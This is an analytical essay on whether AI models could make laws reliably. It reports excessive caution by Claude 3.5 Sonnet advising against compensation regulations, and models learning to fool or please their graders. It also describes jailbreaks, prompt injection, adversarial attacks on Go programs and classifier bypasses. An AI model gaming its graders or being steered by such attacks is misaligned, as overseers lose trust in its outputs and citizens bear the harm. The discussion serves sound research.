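One possible reason is that no algorithm can judge some kinds of output correctly every time. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) worked out when a perfect filter can exist. Let $G(u,r)$ be the text a model produces from prompt $u$ when its random choices are $r$, and let $B$ be the set of forbidden texts. A guard is an algorithm that takes a prompt and an output and either blocks or passes the output. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The policy $B$ is decidable if some algorithm can always determine whether a text belongs to $B$.

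Their Theorem 1 assumes that the model can emit any finite string of symbols. In that case,

$$\text{an exact guard exists} \iff B \text{ is decidable}$$

If an algorithm can recognise the forbidden texts, an exact guard can just run it. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether some text $w$ is forbidden. We try prompts and random choices in order until the model produces $w$. The search must end, because the model can produce any text. We then give the guard that prompt together with $w$, and its answer is correct. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides $B$, so if no such algorithm exists, no exact guard exists either.

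A guard for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, correcting them all would produce an exact guard, which an undecidable policy cannot have. A guard that lets no forbidden text through must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

Many simple policies, such as a ban on certain phrases, are decidable, but a policy about what programs do is usually undecidable. Suppose a developer bans programs that delete a user's files. For any calculation, someone could write a program that carries it out and then deletes a file. That program breaks the ban only if the calculation finishes. A guard that judged all such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine which calculations finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every calculation.

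The theorem does not rule out an exact guard for a real model. Real models stop at some maximum length, so they can produce only a finite set of texts, and a finite set always has an exact guard, such as a table that lists the right verdict for each text. With 100,000 possible tokens and outputs of 1,000 tokens, the table would need $10^{5000}$ entries, so nobody could build it, though a particular system might have a simpler exact guard.

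The theorem also sets no minimum on how often a guard errs in practice, since all of its mistakes might be on texts that hardly ever come up. But an attacker would look for those texts. Amer and colleagues show that if a share $\alpha$ of uses come from attackers, who succeed with probability $\sigma$ and then do damage of at least $\lambda$, the expected loss per use is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. With one attacker in 10,000 uses, a 1% success rate and damage of £10 million, the bound is £10 per use, no matter how rarely the guard errs for everyone else.

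The theorem also doesn't show that judging statutes is undecidable. To prove that, someone would have to define precisely which laws are bad, and then show that a perfect judge of laws could solve a problem no algorithm can solve. Amer and colleagues take the set of forbidden texts as given, but for laws, writing down that set may be the harder part.

Two other results apply to systems closer to real ones. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers models with limited output whose users may know a private code. Any innocent text could then encode a harmful one, so a filter that sees only the output has to permit everything or nothing. This assumes the model can carry out any encoding the user asks for. The result helps explain why Anthropic's newer classifier reads the request as well as the answer, a change that more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks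 in human tests. It has little bearing on statutes, because governments publish them for everyone to read. The paper also points out that a user can combine several harmless answers into something harmful, and laws can combine in that way too.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study what filters can do in a reasonable amount of time. They assume that certain puzzles are quick to set but take a known amount of computing to solve. Under that assumption, they prove that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can tell dangerous prompts from innocent ones, because a prompt can hide a dangerous request in a puzzle that only the model has time to solve. They prove a similar result for filters that check outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They infer that carrying out an action may sometimes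 be the only way to judge how harmful it is.

A law might be an action of that kind. But the proofs by Ball and colleagues use contrived models and, for outputs, a contrived standard of harm. Whether anyone can judge a real bill in advance depends on the bill.

### A harmful bill with no harmful sentence

Suppose the housing bill is very simple. It pays £3,000 a year to every household that earns less than £20,000 and nothing to anyone else. Ignoring tax, a household with earnings $y$ ends up with

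$$N(y) = \begin{cases} y + 3{,}000 & \text{if } y < 20{,}000 \\ y & \text{if } y \ge 20{,}000 \end{cases}$$

A household that earns £19,900 has £22,900 to live on. If its earnings rise by £200 to £20,100, it has £20,100 to live on, which is £2,800 less than before.

This bill would harm people near the limit, even though no sentence in it is objectionable. A classifier that looked for cruel or discriminatory language would not flag it, and a busy legislator might miss the problem too.

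Software can easily find this sort of fault. It could calculate $N(y)$ for incomes from zero to £60,000 in steps of £100, which takes about 600 calculations, and flag any point where earning more leaves a household with less. Amer and colleagues note that one can judge a program by running it if it is certain to stop within a known time, and a benefit formula is such a program.

Simulation can also catch harms that arise when laws combine. For example, one benefit might shrink by 50p for each extra pound a household earns, and another by 60p. Neither rule alone would leave a household worse off after a pay rise, but a household that receives both would lose £1.10 in benefits for every extra pound. To find this, a program would need the rules of every benefit, but no information about human behaviour.

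The cost of the bill is harder to predict because it depends on what people do. Suppose that 40,000 households earn between £20,000 and £23,000. Nearly all of them would have more money if they earned £19,999 and claimed the benefit, and they could work less as well. If 5% of them cut their hours to qualify, the ministry pays 2,000 extra claims, which cost £6 million a year. If 30% do, it pays 12,000, which cost £36 million. Employers might also hold wages just under the limit, and landlords might raise rents.

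A simulation can include all these responses, but somebody has to estimate how large each one is. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts of randomised trials suggest that a model could make useful estimates. The ministry could also try the benefit in a few towns first. Neither method is very reliable for a national scheme, because employers may not change their wages for a small pilot.

The usual remedy for the cliff edge is to withdraw the benefit gradually. If it shrank by 50p for each pound earned above £20,000, it would reach zero at £26,000, and the household that moved from £19,900 to £20,100 would be £150 better off. But with 80,000 households spread evenly between £20,000 and £26,000, the change would cost £120 million a year. The ministry could avoid this cost by starting the withdrawal at £14,000 and ending it at £20,000, but a household on £17,000 would then get £1,500 instead of £3,000. The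 ministry can use simulation to find out who gains and loses from each design, but it would still have to choose between them.

### Why the methods for output bans don't carry over

Anthropic could train its classifiers because someone had written down what to restrict. A bad law is one whose effects are worse than those of the available alternatives, by the standards of the people it governs. That definition doesn't help much with training, because the text of a bill doesn't determine its label. The same bill can be bad in a country that could have adopted a more gradual version and reasonable in one that couldn't. A developer could use a model to generate 10,000 examples of bad housing bills, but the labels would only reflect what the model already classifies as bad.

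Developers also get quick feedback on output bans. In tests of Anthropic's newer classifiers, people made nearly two attempts per minute, and a grader could score each result soon afterwards. A parliament may pass only about a hundred laws a year, and their effects, like those of Chaubard's business tax, are slow to appear and hard to trace to a cause.

ACCount, the LessWrong user who asked whether to start training AI in policy-making, makes this point by comparing policy with programming. Programmers have compilers, which reject code that breaks the rules of the language, and unit tests, which check that each part of a program gives the right answer, but policymakers have neither. This difference matters more now than it did in April 2025, because much of AI developers' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from automatic checks. The check for cliff edges would be a kind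 of unit test, and a ministry could write many more like it. These tests would cover arithmetic and consistency but not most of what people argue about.

ACCount thinks it is risky to rely on human raters instead, because experts disagree so strongly about policy. The disagreement can make the training signal itself inconsistent. Suppose three raters compare the versions of the housing benefit:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
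|---|---|---|---|
| Wants simple rules, then low cost | Cliff edge | Withdraw below £20,000 | Withdraw above £20,000 |
| Wants no cliff edge, then low cost | Withdraw below £20,000 | Withdraw above £20,000 | Cliff edge |
| Wants generous payments | Withdraw above £20,000 | Cliff edge | Withdraw below £20,000 |

Two of the three raters prefer the cliff edge to withdrawal below £20,000, two prefer withdrawal below £20,000 to withdrawal above it, and two prefer withdrawal above £20,000 to the cliff edge. Each design loses to another by a majority, so no way of scoring the three can match all the majority preferences. Training would still produce a model with some preference, but that preference might depend on which comparisons came up most often. Raters can disagree about weapons too, but very few want a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent.

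Overblocking works poorly for laws as well. Let $p$ be the probability that a text is harmful, $h$ the harm if the system passes a harmful one, and $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. The system should block whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}$$

If releasing a weapons recipe does 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a student's harmless question, the system should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. It then only has to recognise requests that are clearly safe. But if rejecting a good housing bill does as much damage as passing a bad one, the system should reject a bill only when it is more likely to be bad than good. That requires it to judge close cases correctly, and models are least consistent on those.

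A small test in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics* (Turobov, 2025) shows what excessive caution might look like in government. Turobov asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a member of a high-level political committee and assess the regulations for the UK's Infected Blood Compensation Scheme, which pays people harmed by contaminated blood from the health service. The model advised against adopting them and recommended a revised version with clearer timelines, budgets and criteria. Turobov considers this outside sensible politics because it treats a moral debt as a procedural problem.

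The test was a single question to a model that is now old, and a newer one might answer differently. It also has no agreed correct answer. A committee member who thought the regulations badly drafted might have given the same advice, and Turobov's verdict on that advice is itself a political judgement. Turobov also complains, more broadly, that the standard benchmarks don't measure political judgement at all, so a model's scores can mislead ministers about what it is ready to do.

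A rule that is sensible when the model writes it can also become a bad one as circumstances change. Suppose that wages and prices both rise by 4% a year while the limit stays at £20,000. A household that earns £19,000 now will earn about £20,550 in two years. It will lose the whole £3,000, though it will be no richer in real terms. The chemistry of a nerve agent, by contrast, will be the same in ten years, even if people find new ways to ask about it.

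### Output bans also depend on meaning

The two tasks differ partly in degree, since only the crudest output bans are lists of words. Anthropic's classifiers have to let a student ask about chemistry but stop someone who wants to make a weapon, though the two may ask similar questions. In cybersecurity, the same discovery can help a system's defenders or its attackers.

People can also disagree about whether a ban has failed. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the bypass was minor. It now proposes to grade jailbreaks partly by how much they add to what other available tools can do,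 which is a comparison with alternatives much like the one in the definition of a bad law.

This weakens the claim that banned outputs have clear definitions and bad laws don't. But the company dealt with the problem in less than three weeks by reproducing the technique, training a new classifier, and confirming that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Kumari reports in *Explained* that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had released a first version of a common framework for grading jailbreaks. Policy experts couldn't settle a dispute about the housing benefit so quickly, because they would have to wait for the results and would still disagree about which results count as good.

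### Could the law itself supply the standard?

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest that developers deal with disagreement about values by drawing on law when they design AI systems. At present, companies write most of the rules that models learn to follow. Laws in a democracy come from a process that people can take part in and mostly accept, even when they dislike the outcome. People who disagree about whether an action is right can often agree on how to find out whether it is legal. Kolt and colleagues note that some output filters already use legal categories, such as defamation.

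They describe three ways to use law. An AI system could obey the rules that would apply to a person in its position. It could borrow judges' methods for interpreting unclear rules. Or developers could copy legal arrangements that help people trust one another. One example is the law of agency, which requires someone acting for another person to stay within the authority they have and sometimes to ask for clarification.

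The first of these would stop an AI policymaker from making some bad laws. A model could check the housing bill against the constitution, human rights law and the treaties a country has signed. But this check would probably not catch the cliff edge, which is legal in most places. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" rather than a complete solution. A policymaker's job is to change the law, so existing law cannot fully determine what a policymaker should do. A model that treated current statutes as the measure of a good outcome would be biased against reform.

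The law of agency seems more promising here. Parliament could state what the benefit is for and require the model to refer back any choice which that purpose doesn't settle. For the choice between the cliff edge and the two forms of gradual withdrawal, the model would set out who gains and loses under each and return the decision. This would make the model more of an adviser, and would avoid some of the problem of disagreement about values by leaving it to people with the authority to settle it.

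### Human legislators have no compiler either

Bad laws are hard for a parliament to avoid for the same reasons they are hard for a model to avoid. Legislators also get feedback late, disagree about goals, and can do harm by doing nothing. People have written many benefits with cliff edges. So the difficulty doesn't by itself count against using a model, and a model that routinely ran the 600 calculations might avoid faults that a tired committee would miss.

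A model's excellent record of refusing to help with weapons is therefore little evidence that it will be just as careful with legislation, though a developer might cite it as reassurance. The record shows that the developer can enforce a written rule when labels are easy to produce and the safety margin is wide, but making good legislation is a task with no such rule, labels or margin.

Models might still learn to recognise bad laws in some other way, as Barnett's argument about GPT-4 suggests. Developers could test part of this ability, as Yanjie He did, with policies whose effects researchers have already measured.

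Bad laws may be easier to avoid than banned outputs in one respect. A popular chatbot holds millions of conversations a day, and a ban fails if a single user gets the forbidden answer, perhaps without anyone else knowing. A ministry needs only one housing bill. It can spend months on the bill, test it in every available simulation, and publish it before it takes effect so that tenants, landlords and economists can look for flaws.

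## Whether human-level capability would remove the problem

Many of the models that failed in these tests are already out of date, and the rest soon will be. Whether the argument from brittleness will still apply once AI is as good as people depends on which abilities have reached that level.

### Three ways to match a minister

A model has human-level skill if it gets routine cases right as often as a competent minister does. It has human-level resistance if lobbyists find it as hard to mislead the model as to mislead the minister. It has human-level aims if it tries to do what the job requires as dependably as a decent official, even when nobody is checking. People can also have one of these qualities without the others. For example, a brilliant minister may be gullible, and a shrewd one may be corrupt.

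Equal skill would weaken the argument least. A model that foresaw and judged a bill's effects as well as a good legislator would avoid about as many bad laws, which would weaken the claim that bad laws are too hard for a model to avoid. But equal skill would not help the model with files written to mislead it. In the earlier invented comparison, the minister was right on 90% of ordinary files and 80% of manipulated ones, while the model was right on only 20% of the manipulated ones. If the model only matched the minister's 90% on ordinary files, it would do worse overall once any of the files were manipulated.

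The argument against using a model would be far weaker if models and ministers were equally resistant to manipulation. Ministers would then have the same weakness, and a government that has to use one or the other would have little reason to count it against only the model. Giving the model the same aims as ministers would address a separate worry, that its training might lead it to write a bad law unprompted. The landlords' association could still deceive an honest model.

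Models already have human-level skill at parts of policymaking, such as forecasting. The important question now is whether models that become more skilled also develop good aims and resistance to adversarial examples.

### Whether better models are harder to fool

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size alone. They trained models with 7.6 million to 12 billion weights on simple classification tasks, then searched for short strings of text that would make each model change a correct answer. On film reviews, the search succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam emails, however, one model was easier to fool than another one-fiftieth its size. On a task about word lengths, size made no difference.

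Size helped more once they added adversarial training. Let $D$ be the computing power a developer spends on that training, and $A$ the computing power an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time. The results roughly fit

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

with $s$ below 1 at every size they studied. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much would only double the attacker's costs. But $k$ was higher for larger models, so each attack cost more to begin with. Howe and colleagues think that defenders of large enough models might eventually have the advantage, if the trend continues.

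*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) also gives some grounds for hope. It compares 21 language models learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, some of them deliberately mislabelled. Models that could barely do the task with correct examples had almost no tolerance for wrong ones. Among the competent models, those with more capacity tended to tolerate more wrong examples. A model may therefore need to be good at a task to resist bad examples, but that may not be enough.

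Tests of stronger models fit that reading. In the prompt-injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack (a correlation of 0.31), which could easily be chance. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often on larger models, falling from 1.3% on the smallest to 1.0% on the middle one and 0.5% on the largest. But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi K2, although the two had similar science scores. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers three recent Anthropic models, reports no steady gain in robustness from one to the next.

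Much the same is true of faults that nobody designed to do harm. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave ten current models tasks from banking, consulting and law, then removed, added or corrupted one piece of the information each task relied on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best score on the clean tasks, at 88.0, but fell to 47.0 on the altered ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is almost equally capable by a general index, fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, but with ten models and 25 tasks of this kind the trend was not statistically significant. In the 30 V4-Flash failures that Xu and colleagues examined, the model had rarely questioned the altered information.

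### More time to think

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this makes OpenAI's early reasoning models harder to attack. They had reason to try something new, and they quote the researcher Nicholas Carlini's assessment of the field: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

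In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make them answer 42. The attacker generally succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

Extra reasoning helped less when the rules were vague. An automated attacker could often word an illicit request so that it was unclear whether answering would break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop it. Zaremba and colleagues compare the models to judges, who apply a clear law better when they have time to think, but an AI policymaker would have to write the law. More reasoning might help it notice that a submission misquotes average rents, but might help much less against a clever argument for a limit of £33,000, because no rule makes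 that figure wrong.

Later work found limits to this benefit. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, so it may not do enough for a weak one. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that extra reasoning can also help smaller open models, but only if it stays hidden from attackers. When attackers could access the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This is awkward for a government, because people expect to see the reasons for a law. A ministry could publish a summary and keep the full reasoning private, but outsiders then couldn't check that the two matched.

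### Weighing rules that conflict

Developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms sometimes conflict. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that many jailbreaks exploit such conflicts by making a refusal look unkind or unhelpful, so that the model's tendency to help overrides its tendency to avoid harm.

Con artists also exploit conflicts between people's wish to help and the rules they are supposed to follow. A caller might claim to be a colleague who is locked out of the system an hour before a deadline, forcing an employee to choose between helping and following the security rules. Millière argues that people resist such tricks better than models because they can stop and deliberate. They can ask what would happen if they refused, or whether there is a safer way to help. The philosopher W. D. Ross illustrated this kind of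 reasoning with someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. The promise matters, but preventing the accident matters more, so all things considered the person should break the promise.

A model that could do the same would need to:

- notice that two norms conflict, even in an unfamiliar situation
- judge how much each norm matters there
- settle the conflict by weighing them
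- act on its conclusion

A model can fail at the last step. Millière found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning and still gave the harmful answer.

In the housing consultation, a minister owes every respondent a fair hearing and owes the public a limit that serves the benefit's purpose. The association might write that small landlords, whom nobody consulted last time, will be ruined unless the limit rises. A good minister can take that seriously without agreeing to the limit the association wants. A model that had only learned to be responsive might not distinguish between the two duties.

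This gives developers a goal, but it doesn't establish how much better people are than models at resisting attacks. Millière relies on research into moral reasoning and confidence tricks, not on a trial that tested people and models with the same attacks. The same research shows that people often fail to deliberate when they are tired, rushed or upset, and a minister who has only an hour to read a file may be all three.

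### Superhuman programs with a simple weakness

The clearest evidence that a highly skilled system can still be easy to exploit comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. The best programs play far better than any person. They also ought to be hard to exploit, since they train by trying to beat an opponent, and an opponent can make only legal moves.

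*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presents an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The researchers trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs can beat the attacker, but it steers the game towards positions in which KataGo's stones form a ring. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is, and the attacker captures it. The attacker won 97% of its games against one superhuman version of KataGo. The attack can still work when KataGo searches 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

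Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in place, as KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a program with a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows how often an attacker won and how many positions the defending program searched per move.

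| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, with newer attacks added (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

For comparison, the December 2023 version needs to search only 64 positions per move to play at a superhuman level.

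The defences did help. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker, and one attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but the programs didn't learn the general idea, so small variations on the ring kept working. A novice can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version, at 512 positions per move, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

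It is hard to say how much of this applies to language models. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, so it may rarely have encountered the odd positions in which it loses. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about lobbying and fraud, and a developer can explain a new trick to it in words. But an outsider who writes to a ministry has far more options than a Go player. The results do show that a system can be much better than any human at a task and still lose to an opponent that human amateurs can beat.

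FAR.AI, some of whose researchers worked on the Go attacks, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that this gap might persist. Defences often make a system less accurate on ordinary inputs. If developers have to give up some capability to gain robustness, the most capable system at any time may be one of the more vulnerable ones. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that someone would solve it only afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would.

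Those were subjective guesses made in 2023, and the best models have since become much harder to attack. But FAR.AI's standard for a solution required only that nobody could exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI would have accepted a system that others could trick into giving them 10% more in a trade. Raising the housing limit from £30,000 to £33,000 is a 10% increase, so a model could meet FAR.AI's standard and still give the landlords' association most of what it wanted.

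### How easily people are persuaded

Human-level resistance to adversarial examples might not be a high standard. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, has suggested that human values have adversarial examples too. People may judge sensibly only in a fairly narrow range of situations, and an AI that searched outside that range could find arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai offers cults and Nazism as possible cases of people exploiting such weaknesses in one another.

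People have some protection, because they feel confused when their intuition and reasoning disagree, and they can then stop to think. Dai doubts that this would protect them against a much more powerful search. An attacker also has the easier task, because it is easy to check whether someone now agrees with you but hard to tell manipulation from useful information. A ministry has the same difficulty with consultation responses, whether a person or a model reads them.

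*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI already is. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who were initially opposed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

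The AI seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were hardly more likely to think an AI or a person had made things up when more of the claims were false. In a separate experiment with real money, professional fundraisers increased donations by an average of 6.6p out of a possible £1, and the AI increased them by 21.3p.

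Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would help somewhat if a minister made a decision months after talking to a persuasive chatbot, but a lobbyist could arrange the conversation for the week of the decision.

No participant in these experiments was a minister with expert advisers and a record to defend, so officials may be harder to persuade. Even so, the results strengthen the case for AI policymakers in one respect, because lobbyists can use the same systems to manipulate human ministers. As these systems become more persuasive, resisting manipulation as well as a human does will offer less protection.

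### Copies and private attempts

Even a model that was exactly as hard to fool as a minister on each attempt could be easier to fool overall. Suppose any one approach has a 1% chance of misleading either of them. A lobbyist who gets three meetings with the minister has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. If the lobbyist can instead try 2,000 approaches on a private copy of the model and then use one that worked, success is almost certain. To bring the lobbyist's chance back to 3%, the model's chance $p$ of being misled on each attempt would have to satisfy

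$$1-(1-p)^{2000} = 1-(0.99)^3, \qquad \text{so } p \approx 0.000015$$

That is about 1 in 66,000. To be as safe as the minister, the model would have to be more than 600 times as resistant to each attempt. Real attempts are not independent, but attackers in the prompt-injection competition did not seem to run out of ideas. Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

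Working on a private copy also helps the attacker avoid detection. A minister who receives a crude approach can report it, warn colleagues and distrust that lobbyist in future, but only the attacker sees the 1,999 other attempts on the copy.

Copying a model also removes the protection of having different decision-makers. If each of nine committee members has an independent 20% chance of being fooled by a submission, the chance that it fools a majority is about 2%. If nine copies of one model with the same 20% chance vote instead, and a text that fools one fools them all, the chance of fooling a majority is 20%. Real committee members are never identical, but they share briefings and party loyalties, so the true difference is smaller.

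Copies also help defenders, because a developer who finds a weakness can fix every copy at once, which is impossible with ministers. But this helps only if defenders find the weakness before attackers do, and the Go results suggest that a determined attacker may find a variation after the fix.

### Trustworthy aims

A model with excellent judgement that is hard to mislead could still pursue the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model may learn to please its graders. Suppose a developer trains a housing model by having economists score its draft bills. The economists care about struggling families, but they give high marks to drafts that look cheap. More training might make the model better at writing bills and also more inclined to make them look cheap. An outsider might exploit this by persuading the model that its graders would prefer a limit of £36,000.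 Further training might correct the tendency, but only if somebody noticed it.

Ministers also try to please the people who judge them, and democracy is partly meant to make them do so. But voters judge a minister after living with the results, while a grader may see only the draft.

The grader is often itself a neural network, with adversarial examples of its own. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that a system in training earns more reward whenever it fools its grader. If a grader wrongly gave top marks to one bad draft in 10,000, someone who tested it on ten drafts would probably never notice. A training run that produced a million bad drafts would reward the model for about 100 of these mistakes. A more capable model might find them faster. FAR.AI adds that human overseers can correct some of this, but that the system may exploit its grader faster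 than they can respond, or learn to fool them too.

Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence of a model's aims than it may seem. Millière argues that training models to refuse harmful requests does not remove their ability to comply, but only makes that ability harder to reach with ordinary prompts. In experiments Millière cites, further training on a few malicious examples brought the harmful behaviour back, and even harmless examples could do so. A ministry that trained a model further on its own past bills might therefore accidentally weaken the model's good behaviour. If the model's drafting also improved, officials might trust it more despite having less reason to.

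## Whether human review and institutional checks could make up for unreliability

A ministry that cannot make its model reliable might still catch the model's mistakes before they do harm. Officials could review each decision, several models could vote on it, or parliament could restrict what the model decides. Governments have begun to use AI in lawmaking, but they have delegated much less to it than their announcements suggest.

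### What governments have handed over

In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted what appears to be the country's first law written entirely by AI (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*). Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, gave ChatGPT a 49-word request for a bill to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. ChatGPT returned a full draft with justifications within seconds. Rosário submitted the draft unchanged, without telling anyone where it came from, and the 36-member council approved it unanimously.

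ChatGPT only drafted the bill; Rosário chose the policy and the council voted on it. But the councillors didn't know that an AI had written the draft, so they couldn't take special care over it. Rosário said afterwards that the bill would never have reached a vote if he had revealed its origin. *AI-Generated Law* approves of the help he got but says he should have disclosed it.

The United Arab Emirates has a more systematic plan. In April 2025 Dubai's ruler announced that AI would regularly suggest updates to the country's laws and speed up new legislation by as much as 70%. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) reports that a government white paper from January 2026 describes AI as an assistant to legislators and keeps people as the decision-makers "at every critical point". Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that in November the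 government was still developing the system and hoped to release it in 2027. Legal specialists will review its drafts.

The Emirati plans for administration go further. In April 2026, the UAE set a target of moving half of all federal government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*.

In the United States, individual lawmakers have mostly adopted AI on their own. KMUW's *Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026) found members of both parties using chatbots to summarise bills or look up background, with no official guidelines. One of them said the chatbots had invented information, especially about case law. But in Virginia, Transformer reports, the governor ordered every state agency to use a commercial AI tool that scans regulations for things to cut, aiming to reduce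 regulation by a third.

In all these places, people still decide what becomes law. The closest American example of AI making decisions is in health care, where private insurers widely use algorithms to approve or deny treatment, even for people on Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older Americans. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, adds that a new federal programme pays companies that use AI to reject requests for care deemed wasteful.

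### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award every public tender, and Rama said this would help make tenders "100% free of corruption".

A year later Diella was not doing this. The head of the public procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had only just finished its technical specifications, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear.

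The government now promises less than it did before. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the Media and Information Agency's official account of a speech by Rama, says technology will support every stage of procurement but people will make the decisions. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama also says a second AI system will join Diella and anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand.

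The agency that built and runs Diella meanwhile faces corruption allegations. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (January 2026) called Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. Prosecutors make the narrower accusation that senior officials at the agency rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and they have charged the agency's director, its deputy director and several businessmen. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that none of the accused had been indicted and that the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. In September El País reported no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing. The former director now has to report to prosecutors, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender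 case*. The case against the officials is serious but unresolved, and so far it doesn't support the claim that Diella was a cover for theft.

### Human sign-off

Governments usually answer worries about AI by promising that a person will approve its work. How much this helps depends on the reviewer. Suppose a model decides which families get an exemption from the income limit, and an official checks each decision. Let $e$ be the share of cases the model gets wrong, $c$ the share of those errors that the official corrects, and $w$ the share of correct decisions that the official wrongly overturns. The share of final decisions that are wrong is then

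$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

Suppose an official reviewing a model's decisions corrects half its errors and overturns 1% of its correct decisions. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, review reduces the error rate to 5.9%. But if the model is wrong only 1% of the time, review raises the error rate to about 1.5%, so an official who knew these rates would have reason to stop overruling the model.

This is one reason officials come to sign off on decisions by habit. An official who checks 20 decisions a day from the better model will see about one error a week, so approving everything will nearly always be right. It will be wrong when a landlords' association has written the file to mislead the model, and nothing warns the official that this file is different. Coglianese also told Transformer that the speed and polish of AI answers may "seduce" policymakers into relying on them.

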